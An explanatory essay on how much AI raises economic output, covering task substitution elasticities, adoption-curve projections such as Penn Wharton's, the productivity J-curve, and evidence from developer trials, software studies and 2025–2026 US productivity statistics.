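Few studies measure σ between tasks directly. Acemoglu's value of about 0.5 comes from Anders Humlum's work on Danish manufacturers that adopted robots. Jones and Tonetti start from the elasticity between capital and labour, which economists have estimated many times. In a review, Gechert and colleagues argue for an average of 0.3, while Oberfield and Raval find 0.5 to 0.7 and Young finds 0.4 to 0.5.

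These estimates are upper limits on σ between tasks. When machines become cheaper, firms use more machine work in tasks that machines already do and also hand over new tasks to them. The studies measure both responses together, but σ describes only the first. Jones and Tonetti's choice of 0.3 is therefore consistent with all three estimates, as 0.2 would be.

Computers provide a second kind of evidence. If σ were above 1, their share of income should have risen as they became cheaper. According to Jones and Tonetti, the share rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent during the internet boom of the late 1990s, and has since fallen to 3.0 per cent. But with σ at 0.5 and a fixed set of tasks, a hundredfold drop in the price of computing should cut its share of spending to roughly a tenth of its earlier level, so computers must have taken over many new tasks to keep the share near 3 per cent. The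 data are from 2024, so they miss most of the recent spending on AI data centres.

A much higher value of σ comes from the pandemic, when people suddenly did many tasks from home. Matthew Barnett, a researcher on AI and growth, used this shift to estimate how well remote work can replace work in person. *Comment on Barnett 2025* gives his range for σ as 0.5 to 10 and the share of tasks suitable for remote work as about 34 per cent. Barnett assumes that AI can do these tasks too. If the remote workforce grew a thousandfold, output would rise 300-fold at σ = 10 but only 1.5- to 3-fold at σ = 0.5.

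The pandemic is poor evidence for the high figure. It showed that people can often do the same task remotely, for example by holding a meeting on video, but the formula depends on whether more meetings, reports and software can make up for having fewer builders and nurses.

All of this evidence comes from ordinary changes in prices and technology. No economy has yet had a third of its tasks become almost free, and σ might be different in one that did, for instance because firms might redesign products to need fewer of the tasks that AI does not speed up.

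Bayesian Investor argues that the debate about σ misses the main issue, because σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. Bayesian Investor expects robots able to do general human work around 2030, and adds that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect of recent AI. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces most of the disagreement between the two camps to how seriously they take weak links.

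The formulas support part of the criticism, because the ceiling on output rises steeply as the slow tasks disappear. With σ at 0.3 and AI doing tasks worth 95 per cent of GDP without limit, output would rise 3.6-fold if the remaining tasks got no extra workers, and 72-fold if everyone moved to them. Jones and Tonetti quote the formula behind the smaller figure, although they are discussing the long run and people can move between tasks in their growth model. Their static examples therefore understate the gain over several decades from automating most of the economy.

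Even economists who expect AI to become extremely capable doubt that it will soon speed up the slow tasks. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) think that AI capabilities are already exploding, yet they consider growth of 4 to 5 per cent a year more reasonable to expect over the next 10 to 15 years than growth above 10 per cent.

### Several answers from one set of conversations

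The January edition of Anthropic's *Economic Index* (2026) shows how much these assumptions matter in practice. It analysed a million conversations with Claude and a million records from businesses that connect Claude to their own software, all from November 2025. Claude estimated how long each task would take a person with and without AI. By these estimates, tasks in the conversations that need a high-school education were 9 times as fast with AI, and college-level tasks were 12 times as fast.

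Anthropic then weighted the speed-ups by wages and added them up with Hulten's theorem, in a form that is exact when σ is 1. The result was an extra 1.8 percentage points of labour productivity growth a year for ten years, or nearly 20 per cent in total. The company went on to relax its assumptions:

| Assumption | Extra growth a year, conversations | Extra growth a year, business records |
|---|---|---|
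| σ = 1, all attempts succeed | 1.8 points | 1.8 points |
| σ = 1, allowing for failures | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| σ = 0.5, all attempts succeed | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| σ = 0.5, allowing for failures | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| σ = 1.5, all attempts succeed | 2.2 | 2.6 |

To allow for failures, Anthropic multiplied the time saved on each task by Claude's success rate. This adjustment matters much less at σ = 0.5, because the tasks that AI does not speed up already limit the gain and the exact speedup on the others makes little difference. The estimate from business records is more sensitive to σ because the records cover a narrower set of tasks, and nearly half of the records involve computing or mathematics.

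The estimate depends more on a threshold given in a footnote than on any row of the table. Anthropic counts only tasks that appear at least 200 times in the million conversations. It chose this threshold because the result matches an earlier estimate from a smaller sample. Including every task that appears at least 15 times would raise the estimate from 1.8 to about 5 points a year. Neither threshold is obviously right, and 15 conversations in a million are weak evidence that a whole occupation uses AI for a task.

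The speed-ups are also far larger than in experiments, where Merali's professionals worked 1.8 times as fast with AI and Peng and colleagues' programmers 2.3 times as fast. This is probably partly because people bring Claude the tasks it does well. But the data predate a year of rapid progress in AI, and Anthropic expects both the range of tasks and the success rate to rise.

The estimates for σ = 0.5 are probably too low for a ten-year forecast, because Anthropic's formula doesn't let workers move time between tasks, even within a single job. Suppose AI makes half of a job ten times as fast. With σ at 0.5, a worker whose hours on each task are fixed produces 1.8 times as much, while one who can move time to the slow half produces 2.3 times as much. Allowing this shift in Anthropic's data would give the same result as its formula at σ = 0.67, between the rows for 0.5 and 1. However, Anthropic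 also raises its estimates by assuming complementarity only within occupations. It keeps σ at 1 between occupations, so in its model a shortage of nurses never limits the value of cheaper software.

### Redirected effort and the O-ring

O-ring automation, which Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb proposed in 2026, centres on a worker's freedom to rearrange the day. The name comes from the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The accident partly inspired a model by the economist Michael Kremer, in which a product's quality is the quality of all its steps multiplied together. If a job has ten steps and each succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the whole job succeeds only 35 per cent of the time. Making nine steps perfect raises that to 90 per cent, and any further gain has to come from improving the tenth.

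Gans and Goldfarb add that when AI takes over some steps of a job, the worker can spend more time on the others and do them better. Suppose a translator's work has four steps, and doubling the time spent on a step raises its quality by 10 per cent. If AI does two of the steps exactly as well as the translator did, the translator can spend twice as long on the other two, and the quality of the whole rises by 21 per cent. But if AI does one of its two steps 20 per cent worse than the translator did, the whole gain disappears.

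As Anthropic summarises the argument, when AI does some of the tasks in a job, the remaining ones become more valuable, so workers' income can rise until AI can do the entire job. Jones's slides for a May 2026 talk at Stanford use radiologists as an example. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are more of them today and they earn more, because they do much besides reading scans. Jones thinks that automating 75 per cent of the tasks in such a job can raise wages. A self-driving car, by contrast, does an Uber driver's whole job and leaves the driver no other task to move to.

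## Why growth rises and then falls back as adoption completes

A ceiling on the output gain does not determine how fast the economy approaches it. A few firms try a new tool early, many more follow once they have seen it work, and the most reluctant come last, so adoption follows an S-shaped curve. If every adopter gains about the same amount, total output follows that curve too. Growth in a given year depends on how many firms start using the tool that year, because earlier adopters keep their gain but do not gain again.

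Suppose AI will eventually make output 10 per cent larger, adoption takes about 20 years, and output per worker would otherwise grow by 1.5 per cent a year. With a logistic curve that is steepest in year 10, the numbers are:

| Year | Adoption completed | Output above its old path | Growth of output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.2% | 1.57% |
| 5 | 12% | 1.2% | 1.92% |
| 10 | 50% | 5.0% | 2.45% |
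| 15 | 88% | 8.8% | 1.89% |
| 20 | 98% | 9.8% | 1.56% |
| 30 | 100% | 10.0% | 1.50% |

AI's contribution to growth peaks in year 10 at 0.95 percentage points, twice the 20-year average. The remaining gain in output is only 5 per cent, compared with the 10 per cent a forecaster would expect from extending the peak rate for another decade.

If adoption took 10 years instead of 20, the boost would peak at 1.9 points and last half as long, but the final gain would be the same. If firms take years to build the extra capital, as in the Solow model, growth rises less at first and takes longer to fall back.

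### The Penn Wharton projection

Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, projected this rise and fall in September 2025. The group estimates that generative AI could do or speed up work that earns 40 per cent of American labour income, and assumes that the same share of GDP is exposed. In its projection, firms eventually find AI worthwhile for 23 per cent of that work, the figure Acemoglu also uses, so AI affects just under 10 per cent of today's GDP. The group expects this share of GDP to reach about 15 per cent over two decades, as AI becomes profitable for more tasks and the exposed industries outgrow the rest. It also projects that labour cost savings on the affected tasks will rise from 25 to 40 per cent.

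To estimate the timing, the group combined the adoption curves of personal computers, the internet, cloud computing and smartphones. Ten years after each technology reached the mass market, 40 to 50 per cent of workers were using it, and adoption then slowed sharply. The group dates generative AI's start to the launch of ChatGPT in 2022 and expects firms to absorb it almost fully within about 15 years.

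In the Penn Wharton projection, AI adds 0.01 percentage points to TFP growth in 2025, 0.09 in 2027 and 0.18 in 2030. The boost peaks at about 0.2 points in 2032, halves by the end of the 2030s and eventually settles a little under 0.04. AI raises output by 1.5 per cent by 2035, nearly 3 per cent by 2055 and 3.7 per cent by 2075. The Congressional Budget Office, which prepares forecasts for the US Congress, expects a slightly smaller boost in the first decade. According to Third Way's *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget*, the office's February 2026 outlook has AI raising TFP growth by 0.1 points a year, compared with an average of about 0.15 in the Penn Wharton projection.

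Most of the long-run gain comes from improvements that the group expects, not from AI as it was in 2025. With the labour share of 57 per cent that Aghion and Bunel use, the starting values give a gain of 1.3 per cent and the later values give 3.4 per cent. The starting saving of 25 per cent is a loose average of seven studies, some of which did not measure labour costs. One found that job applicants were 8 per cent more likely to be hired when software helped them write their résumés.

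The Penn Wharton group's exposed share is twice Acemoglu's because the two read the same data differently. Eloundou and colleagues sorted tasks into five categories by how much of each task AI could do well, and scored the categories 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Acemoglu treated the scores as percentages, so he took 0.5 to mean that AI could do only half of a task. He left that category out, although it covers tasks of which AI could do 50 to 90 per cent.

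| Share of the task AI could do | Acemoglu's weight | Penn Wharton's weight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Up to 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 50–90% | 0 | 0.7 |
| 90–99% | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| All | 1 | 1 |

Penn Wharton's weights are closer to the original definitions. Including tasks that AI could do less than half of, with a weight of 0.25, would raise the exposed share to 48 per cent and the gain by 2075 to 4.4 per cent.

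The group leaves out changes in product quality, new products, new kinds of work, and any effect of AI on innovation. It also gives the same percentages for GDP as for TFP. If capital catches up as in the Solow model and the capital share is 0.4, a 3.7 per cent rise in TFP eventually raises output by about 6 per cent.

The lasting 0.04-point increase in growth is also doubtful. The group argues that the industries most exposed to AI have the fastest underlying TFP growth, and that AI will make them a larger part of the economy. But if σ is below 1, AI would shrink these industries' share of spending, as in Baumol's account, and its lasting effect on growth would be slightly negative.

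### Light bulbs, dynamos and microscopes

*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) uses the light bulb as an example of an invention whose boost to growth ends. Good lighting made work easier and safer, so productivity rose as workplaces installed bulbs. Once nearly every workplace had them, they brought no further direct gain. In Penn Wharton's projection, AI follows much the same pattern, except that it improves somewhat during adoption.

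The electric dynamo, which turns mechanical energy into electricity, had a longer effect. Factories used to drive their machines with belts connected to a steam engine. Replacing the belts with wires and motors saved energy in most factories and let owners rearrange production, which brought another gain. Economists call such inventions general-purpose technologies, meaning that they spread widely, lead to further inventions and keep improving. Baily and colleagues describe their effect on growth as a series of overlapping light-bulb effects.

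The numbers in the first table illustrate this. If a new wave of inventions worth 10 per cent of output began every ten years, each would take off as the previous one faded, and the boost to growth would stay between about 0.8 and 1.1 percentage points. After the final wave, growth would fall back as it does in the table.

Inventions such as the compound microscope, the printing press, and the DNA sequencer make research more productive. They can raise growth for a long time because they make every later discovery they help with easier.

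Baily and colleagues conclude that generative AI is both a general-purpose technology, like the dynamo, and a research tool, like the microscope. Their evidence is strongest on continued improvement. In 2007, a $349 Nvidia graphics chip cost about $1,160 per teraflop, a measure of computing speed, and by 2024 a $299 chip cost about $20 per teraflop. Better algorithms halved the cost of training a model of a given size about every eight months. Generative AI has also led to many spin-off inventions, including chat interfaces, coding assistants and agents that handle hospital paperwork.

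AI adoption was the weak point in 2025, when only about 9 per cent of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up paper, puts the figure at 17 per cent in March 2026. A McKinsey survey found 88 per cent, but it mostly covers large corporations. Half of American workers had used AI at work by the end of 2025, though only 13 per cent used it every day.

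The case for the microscope rests mainly on signs that researchers use AI, with little evidence that they discover more with it. Scientists hold 0.9 per cent of American jobs and account for 6.4 per cent of requests to Claude, but tasks that are clearly part of scientific discovery, such as modelling a physical system, make up 0.9 per cent of requests. Baily and colleagues also point to a 50 per cent rise in American patents related to AI. Most of that rise came in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT, and the patents are for inventions about AI, not inventions made with its help. Early drafts of the 2025 paper cited a study of faster discovery in materials science, which Baily and colleagues dropped after the university of the study's author questioned it.

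They expect the gains to come slowly. The 2025 paper notes that economies have historically taken a long time to absorb revolutionary technologies, and in *Generative AI* Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) again expect a sustained effect on productivity that takes a long time to arrive.

### The American surge of 1995 to 2004

Computers and the internet are on Baily and colleagues' list of general-purpose technologies, yet they raised American productivity growth for less than a decade. According to *The Recent Rise and Fall of Rapid Productivity Growth* (Fernald and Wang, 2015), output per hour in American business grew by about 1.5 per cent a year from the early 1970s to 1995. Growth then ran at more than double that rate until about the end of 2003, before returning to roughly its old pace. Those eight fast years left productivity at least 12 per cent higher than it would have been at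 the old pace. That gain is a little larger than the one in the first table and took less than half the time.

The financial crisis did not cause the slowdown, which began earlier. *Productivity and Potential Output Before, During, and After the Great Recession* (Fernald, 2014) finds a statistical break in productivity growth at the end of 2003, four years before the recession began. The date depends on the measure, but all estimates fall before the recession. Housing, finance and natural resources, the industries with the most unusual patterns in the 2000s, do not explain the slowdown either, because productivity growth slowed even more in the rest of the economy.

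The surge moved from the firms that made information technology to those that used it. In the late 1990s, technology producers made up only 5 per cent of the economy but accounted for more than half of TFP growth, partly because competition among chip makers brought new chips to market faster. In the early 2000s, the largest change came in industries that used the technology heavily, such as wholesale trade and telecommunications. Fernald and Wang point out that retailers had by then done much of their reorganising, so later gains were smaller. Between 2004 and 2007, the contributions of both producers and heavy users fell.

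This pattern fits an adoption curve well, but it does not prove that the gains from computers stopped. Growth without computers might have fallen below 1.5 per cent after 2003, and computers would then still have been adding to growth. Fernald and Wang leave open whether the slowdown was a pause or the end. Baily and colleagues take seriously the possibility of a falling trend, because machine learning, the older form of AI behind search engines and online recommendations, may now be adding less to growth than it used to. Generative AI would then have to match machine learning's past contribution just to keep productivity growing at its recent rate.

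The end of rapid adoption can also hurt the firms that built for it. Baily and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 per cent of the long-distance optical fibres in Europe and North America carried any signal by late 2002. They blame this overbuilding for much of the 2001 downturn and see a similar risk in today's data centres.

### The productivity J-curve

The benefits of computers took decades to show up in the statistics. Engineers had invented the transistor and worked out the basics of computer design by the end of the 1940s, about fifty years before growth surged. Part of that delay was real, because firms had to change how they worked before computers were much use to them, but part of it may reflect what statisticians count.

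*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) argues that official figures understate productivity growth in the early years of a general-purpose technology and overstate it later. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who produce 100 units a year. For three years, five of them redesign the firm's work around AI while the other 95 carry on as before. Official output falls to 95 units a year, so measured productivity drops by 5 per cent. But those five workers have produced a better way of working, which the statistics mostly leave out.

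In the fourth year, all 100 workers return to production and make 103 units. Measured productivity jumps by 8.4 per cent. Most of the jump only reverses the earlier fall, and the extra three units are the return on three years of uncounted investment. Over time, measured productivity traces a J shape, dipping and then climbing above its starting point.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the idea to American data on computer hardware and software and found that, after counting these hidden investments, TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9 per cent higher than the official figure. So even decades after firms began to buy computers, the official statistics had missed more output than they later overcounted. Economists can't observe hidden investment directly, so the size of the gap depends on how they estimate it.

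The American surge offers some support. Fernald finds that TFP in industries that used information technology heavily bulged in the early 2000s, after spending on the technology had slowed, as one would expect if firms were benefiting from earlier reorganisation.

Because of the J-curve, the measured hump in growth from AI would probably arrive later than the real one and look steeper. Weak productivity figures in the first years of adoption would not show that AI has failed, and a sudden jump afterwards would overstate how fast AI was improving at the time. But firms can also reorganise badly, in which case the dip is a loss. Economists can distinguish the two cases only by whether output later rises.

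### Whether better AI restarts the curve

Concord Coalition's *The Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence* reports that Kent Smetters, who directs the Penn Wharton group, says the group's figures apply to the type of AI in wide use today. AI changes much more than the light bulb did as it spreads from the first workplaces to the last, and people who already use it can switch to a better model almost at once.

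The projection assumes little improvement by recent standards. The labour saving rises from 25 to 40 per cent over several decades, which cuts the time people spend on the affected tasks by a further fifth. At the pace Merali measured, with time per task falling by about 8 per cent a year, the same improvement would take less than three years.

Suppose adoption were complete, with AI affecting tasks worth 15 per cent of GDP and saving 40 per cent of their labour, and new models went on cutting the remaining time by 8 per cent a year. With a labour share of 57 per cent and σ at 0.5, the continuing boost to TFP growth would be:

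| Years after adoption is complete | Boost to TFP growth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 points |
| 10 | 0.38 points |
| 20 | 0.25 points |
| 40 | 0.11 points |

Even 20 years after adoption ended, the boost would be larger than the peak in Penn Wharton's projection, but it would still fade because of Baumol's cost disease. Merali's 8 per cent may be too high for a whole economy, since it comes from short tasks in experiments. In real firms, people would still need time to check results and agree on decisions.

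Spreading AI to more tasks would raise TFP more than speeding up the tasks it is already used for. By the simple formula behind the projection, AI that saves 40 per cent of the labour in 15 per cent of the economy raises TFP by 3.4 per cent. Doubling the saving to 80 per cent increases the gain to 6.8 per cent, while instead using AI for all the exposed work, which is 40 per cent of the economy, increases it to 9.1 per cent. Doing both increases it to 18 per cent. New uses usually need new adoption as well, so growth could start rising again before the first rise had faded.

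Computers give a reason for doubt, since chips kept getting cheaper after 2004 while productivity growth stayed slow. Cheaper computing was not enough once firms had made the most valuable changes. For AI to do better, new models have to do work that older ones could not. METR's time horizons give some evidence of this. They have lengthened from minutes of human work to many hours, and a model that can finish a day's task could take on projects that firms never gave to a chatbot. But the horizons cover only software, so they do not show how quickly AI will reach the building sites, hospitals and kindergartens where people still do most of the work.

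## What measurements of workers, firms and national output show

The models in the earlier sections predict that AI's gains shrink on the way from single tasks to the whole economy. Researchers can now check this at several points in between. They know most about software development, because developers' tools record nearly every step of the work.

### Workers

In one of the first large workplace studies, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed about 5,000 customer-support agents at a software company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies during customer chats. Comparing agents who had it with agents still waiting for it, they found that it raised problems solved per hour by 14 per cent. New and less skilled agents gained 34 per cent, while the most experienced gained almost nothing. If an assistant mainly brings newcomers up to the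 level of their best colleagues, its benefit cannot exceed the gap between them.

Most other studies also find sizeable gains. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives gains of 20 to 60 per cent in controlled studies and 15 to 30 per cent in most workplace experiments. Likewise, in the coding trials described earlier, freelancers who all wrote the same small program gained much more than developers doing their ordinary work. Experimenters tend to pick tasks that suit AI, and a working day includes many that do not.

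Experienced developers working on their own projects have been the hardest test of whether AI speeds up work. In METR's first trial, in early 2025, 16 such developers supplied 246 tasks, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (95 per cent confidence interval: 2 to 39 per cent), but the developers believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster.

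METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial now needed 18 per cent less time with AI (interval: 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more). The 47 new developers needed 4 per cent less (interval: 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). Both intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI had no effect.

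METR thinks these figures probably understate the gain, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and some refused to take part. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks for which AI was not allowed. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave people less reason to accept the restriction. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

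METR's newest trial, reported in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids the problem by giving everyone AI. Participants spent eight hours speeding up a program that adapts an existing AI model to new data, some using Claude Opus 4.6 and others the newer Claude Fable 5. The second group needed only about 4.4 hours to match what the first achieved in eight, so the newer model made them 1.8 times as fast. The pilot did not measure how much either model helps compared with no AI, and a program's running time is easier to measure and improve than most work. Still, it shows that people who already had a good model could gain a great deal from a better one.

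Speed is also a poor guide to value. In a METR (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, the median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR phrased the question about value. One reason is that people do more of the tasks that have become faster to do. A researcher who can get an interactive dashboard in ten minutes will ask for one, even if the project hardly needs it.

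Even the lower answers may be too high. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied, and METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between perceived and actual speed, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

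### From code to finished software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the gain through each stage of making software. They combined activity on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, with records of which AI tools more than 100,000 developers used. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had access to AI. Their data cover three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that complete a whole assignment on their own. Developers who had adopted all three produced the following, relative to what they would have done without AI:

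| Stage | Output relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (published versions) | 1.3 times |

The gain also narrows between lines of code and releases for the individual tools. Autocomplete added 228 per cent to lines of code and 10 per cent to releases, and the agents that work alongside developers added 741 per cent and 20 per cent.

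The last step is getting released software to users. Demirer and colleagues found more new applications since mid-2025 in Apple's and Google's app stores and the Chrome extension store, but little change on SourceForge, a site for open-source software. Total use of new applications in their first three months did not rise on any of the four. The extra applications may be poor, or users may need longer to find them, and the data cannot separate these explanations. They cite a similar result for books, where language models tripled the number of new releases on Amazon between 2022 and 2025 while average quality fell.

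Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution, σ, of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and the human effort needed at the next. Earlier evidence on σ between tasks was mostly indirect. The estimate agrees with the 0.2 to 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assume. In the weak-link formula, if coding makes up half the cost of software and σ is 0.25, unlimited free code would raise output by 26 per cent if people spent the same time as before on everything else, and by 150 per cent if they moved all their coding time to the other work. The measured 30 per cent rise in releases is close to the first figure. The comparison is rough because the model used by Demirer and colleagues has more stages than this formula, but it suggests that much of the possible gain depends on teams reorganising.

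*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), a study of whole companies, found a smaller effect. It used data from Jellyfish, whose software tracks the work of engineering teams. The data cover 718 firms and about 300 million events, such as code changes, calendar entries and completed tasks, from January 2021 to March 2026. Firms adopted AI at different times, partly because security checks and legal approval took longer at some than at others, so Chen and Stratton could compare early adopters with firms that had not yet started.

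Chen and Stratton found that AI agents raised lines of code by 30 per cent, commits by 20 per cent and pull requests by 23 per cent. These increases are far smaller than those on GitHub, probably because they count everyone at a firm that adopts AI, including people who don't use it. Finished work, measured by the tasks and projects that teams marked as complete, rose slightly, but the change was not statistically significant, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12 per cent. Larger tasks could have hidden a gain, but teams did not seem to be taking them on.

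Chen and Stratton trace the loss to code review, where a colleague checks a change before it goes live. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers wrote more comments, and they sent back a larger share of changes for revision. In the weak-link model, AI leaves the slow task unchanged, but here it made that task bigger, because there was more code to check and more of it needed correction.

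The study does not rule out an increase of up to 12 per cent in finished work, which would matter a great deal to a firm. But the effect on the national economy would be small. If the software industry, which is about 2 per cent of American GDP, produced 30 per cent more with the same people and machines, GDP would rise by roughly 0.5 per cent. Larger gains would have to come from programmers in other industries or from other kinds of work.

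### Whether returns diminish across firms

Forecasters who extend the gains of early adopters to the whole economy assume that later and less suitable firms will benefit as much. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (Agyekum, 2026) proposes a way to test this assumption. The method measures the share of each firm's payroll from 2019 to 2021, before ChatGPT, that went to occupations exposed to generative AI, then compares how productivity changed after 2022 in more and less exposed firms within the same industry.

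The extra productivity rises with exposure in a straight line if returns are constant, and more slowly at higher exposure if they diminish. The main test estimates separate slopes for firms below and above median exposure to see whether the second is smaller. Agyekum also tests whether firms that adopt AI only because they are highly exposed gain less than the others, and whether a firm's gain stops growing some years after adoption.

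So far Agyekum has run the method only on a simulated economy of 20,000 firms with diminishing returns built in. The estimated effect of an extra standard deviation of exposure was a productivity gain of 1.4 per cent below the median and 0.4 per cent above it. The method detected the flattening in 28 of 30 simulations but understated it, since the estimated drop in slope was about 70 per cent of the true one. The question in the paper's title remains open for real firms until Agyekum can apply the method to Canadian tax and employment records.

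The method also cannot measure the full size of the gain, only its shape, because every firm has some exposure to AI. All the simulations used to estimate the detection rate had diminishing returns built in, so they cannot show how often the test would report flattening where none exists. Flattening across firms also does not establish that the gain levels off over time, because each new AI model could raise the whole line. The test of what happens after adoption comes closer to measuring change over time, but it uses firms that adopted older forms of AI between 2017 and 2021.

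Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard combined surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations with official records of earnings and hours, and found that adopting chatbots had only small effects on either. This is weak evidence about output, because a worker who finishes sooner may do more in the same hours or work at an easier pace, and neither shows up in records of pay and hours. But it suggests that task-level gains had not yet changed the labour market much.

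### National output

American output per hour rose by 2.2 per cent in 2025, according to Used Car News' *Productivity Jumped in Q4*, which draws on the official figures. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on 8 December, reports that output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since the third quarter of 2020. An annual rate assumes that the quarter's pace lasts for a year. Output per hour actually rose by 1.2 per cent over the three months and was 2.4 per cent higher than a year earlier.

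Productivity estimates for single quarters are unreliable. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first put growth in the third quarter of 2026 at 3.6 per cent, then raised it to 4.9 five weeks later. Its first figure for the third quarter of 2025 was also 4.9 per cent, which it raised to 5.2 in March 2026. It must have cut that figure since, because it now calls the 4.9 per cent for 2026 the highest rate since 2020. The March revision raised productivity growth for 2024 and 2025 because people had worked fewer hours than the Bureau had thought, while its estimate of output did not change.

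Averages over longer periods are steadier. Output per hour has grown by 2.3 per cent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 per cent between 2007 and 2019, so it is now about 5 per cent higher than it would have been at the earlier rate. But the average since 1947 is 2.2 per cent, so the recent growth could equally be a return to normal after a weak decade. Almost half of the period since 2019 also came before ChatGPT was released.

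The timing of the acceleration is more consistent with AI as the cause than its size is. In *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*, Batten dates the acceleration to the beginning of 2023, just after ChatGPT came out, and puts productivity growth from then until the third quarter of 2025 at 2.7 per cent a year. Over that time output per hour rose about 3.3 per cent more than it would have at the 2007–2019 pace.

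The Bureau's release does not mention AI, and official statistics do not break growth down by technology. The Penn Wharton and Congressional Budget Office projections put AI's contribution to growth in these years at about 0.1 percentage points a year or less.

A bottom-up calculation allows for a larger contribution from AI. At the end of 2025, 13 per cent of American workers used AI every day. If it made them 15 to 30 per cent more effective in everything they did, the whole workforce would be 2 to 4 per cent more effective, and output per hour would be about 1.2 to 2.3 per cent higher before firms added any capital. If AI helped with only a quarter of their work, output per hour would be 0.3 to 0.6 per cent higher. AI could therefore explain about 10 to 70 per cent of the extra 3.3 per cent. The software studies suggest the lower end, because they find that much of the gain on single tasks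 never reaches the finished product.

Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, output per hour rose by 5.0 per cent in non-financial corporations and fell by 0.1 per cent in manufacturing. This is roughly the pattern one would expect from AI, which should help offices more than factories. But the difference is hard to interpret, because the Bureau measures manufacturing output differently and manufacturing productivity also hardly grew for more than a decade before 2019.

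Real hourly compensation rose by 0.7 per cent over the year, less than a third as much as output per hour. Labour's share of output fell to 52.7 per cent, the lowest since the series began in 1947. In Acemoglu's equations, wages also rise by about a third as much as output when AI makes workers more efficient and the capital stock has not yet adjusted. One year of data is not enough to distinguish this mechanism from the many others that affect pay.

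Official output figures may also miss the work that firms put into reorganising around AI, as the J-curve argument holds. If so, productivity has grown faster than they show.

### Forty-five times as much code

Some of the most striking numbers about AI measure activity, which can grow much faster than the value of what people produce. For example, Anthropic reported that its engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

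Anthropic reported that its contributors each merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter as between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used this figure to estimate the rise in researchers' total output. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, AI helps with nothing else, and σ between coding and other work is 1, their output rises to the square root of 8, or about 2.8, times its earlier level. Kwa lowered the estimate to about 2.5 because AI probably speeds up routine code more than important code.

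Kwa also found that the answer hardly depends on σ. With σ anywhere between 0.5 and 2, it stays between 2.7 and 2.9. This is a coincidence of the number 8, and it disappears when the same equations are applied to a 45-fold increase:

| σ between coding and other work | Output if code rises 8-fold | Output if code rises 45-fold | Coding speed-up needed for 45-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7 times | 3.7 times | about 550 times |
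| 1 | 2.8 times | 6.7 times | 45 times |
| 2 | 2.9 times | 12.2 times | about 23 times |

When σ is low, people respond to faster coding by moving their time to the work that holds them back, so only an enormous speed-up could produce so much more code. At a σ of 0.25, the estimate by Demirer and colleagues, engineers would have to code more than 250,000 times as fast as before, which is implausible. Either coding and other research work are much better substitutes at Anthropic than on GitHub, or most of the additional lines are worth far less than the old ones.

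Some evidence supports the second explanation. In METR's first trial, the developers who worked both with and without AI wrote about 1.8 times as many lines of code per task when they could use it, though the interval runs from 1.2 to 2.6. Kwa also describes "barely useful code" that METR's staff would never have written by hand, such as a program that diagrams the dependencies between a project's tasks.

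The speed of the increase is another reason for caution. Code per contributor was 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026, 8 times in the second and more than 45 times in the third. The last two figures have different baselines and may count people differently, which could explain part of the jump. Engineers at Anthropic also increasingly direct AI instead of writing code themselves, so the number of lines depends mostly on how many agents they run.

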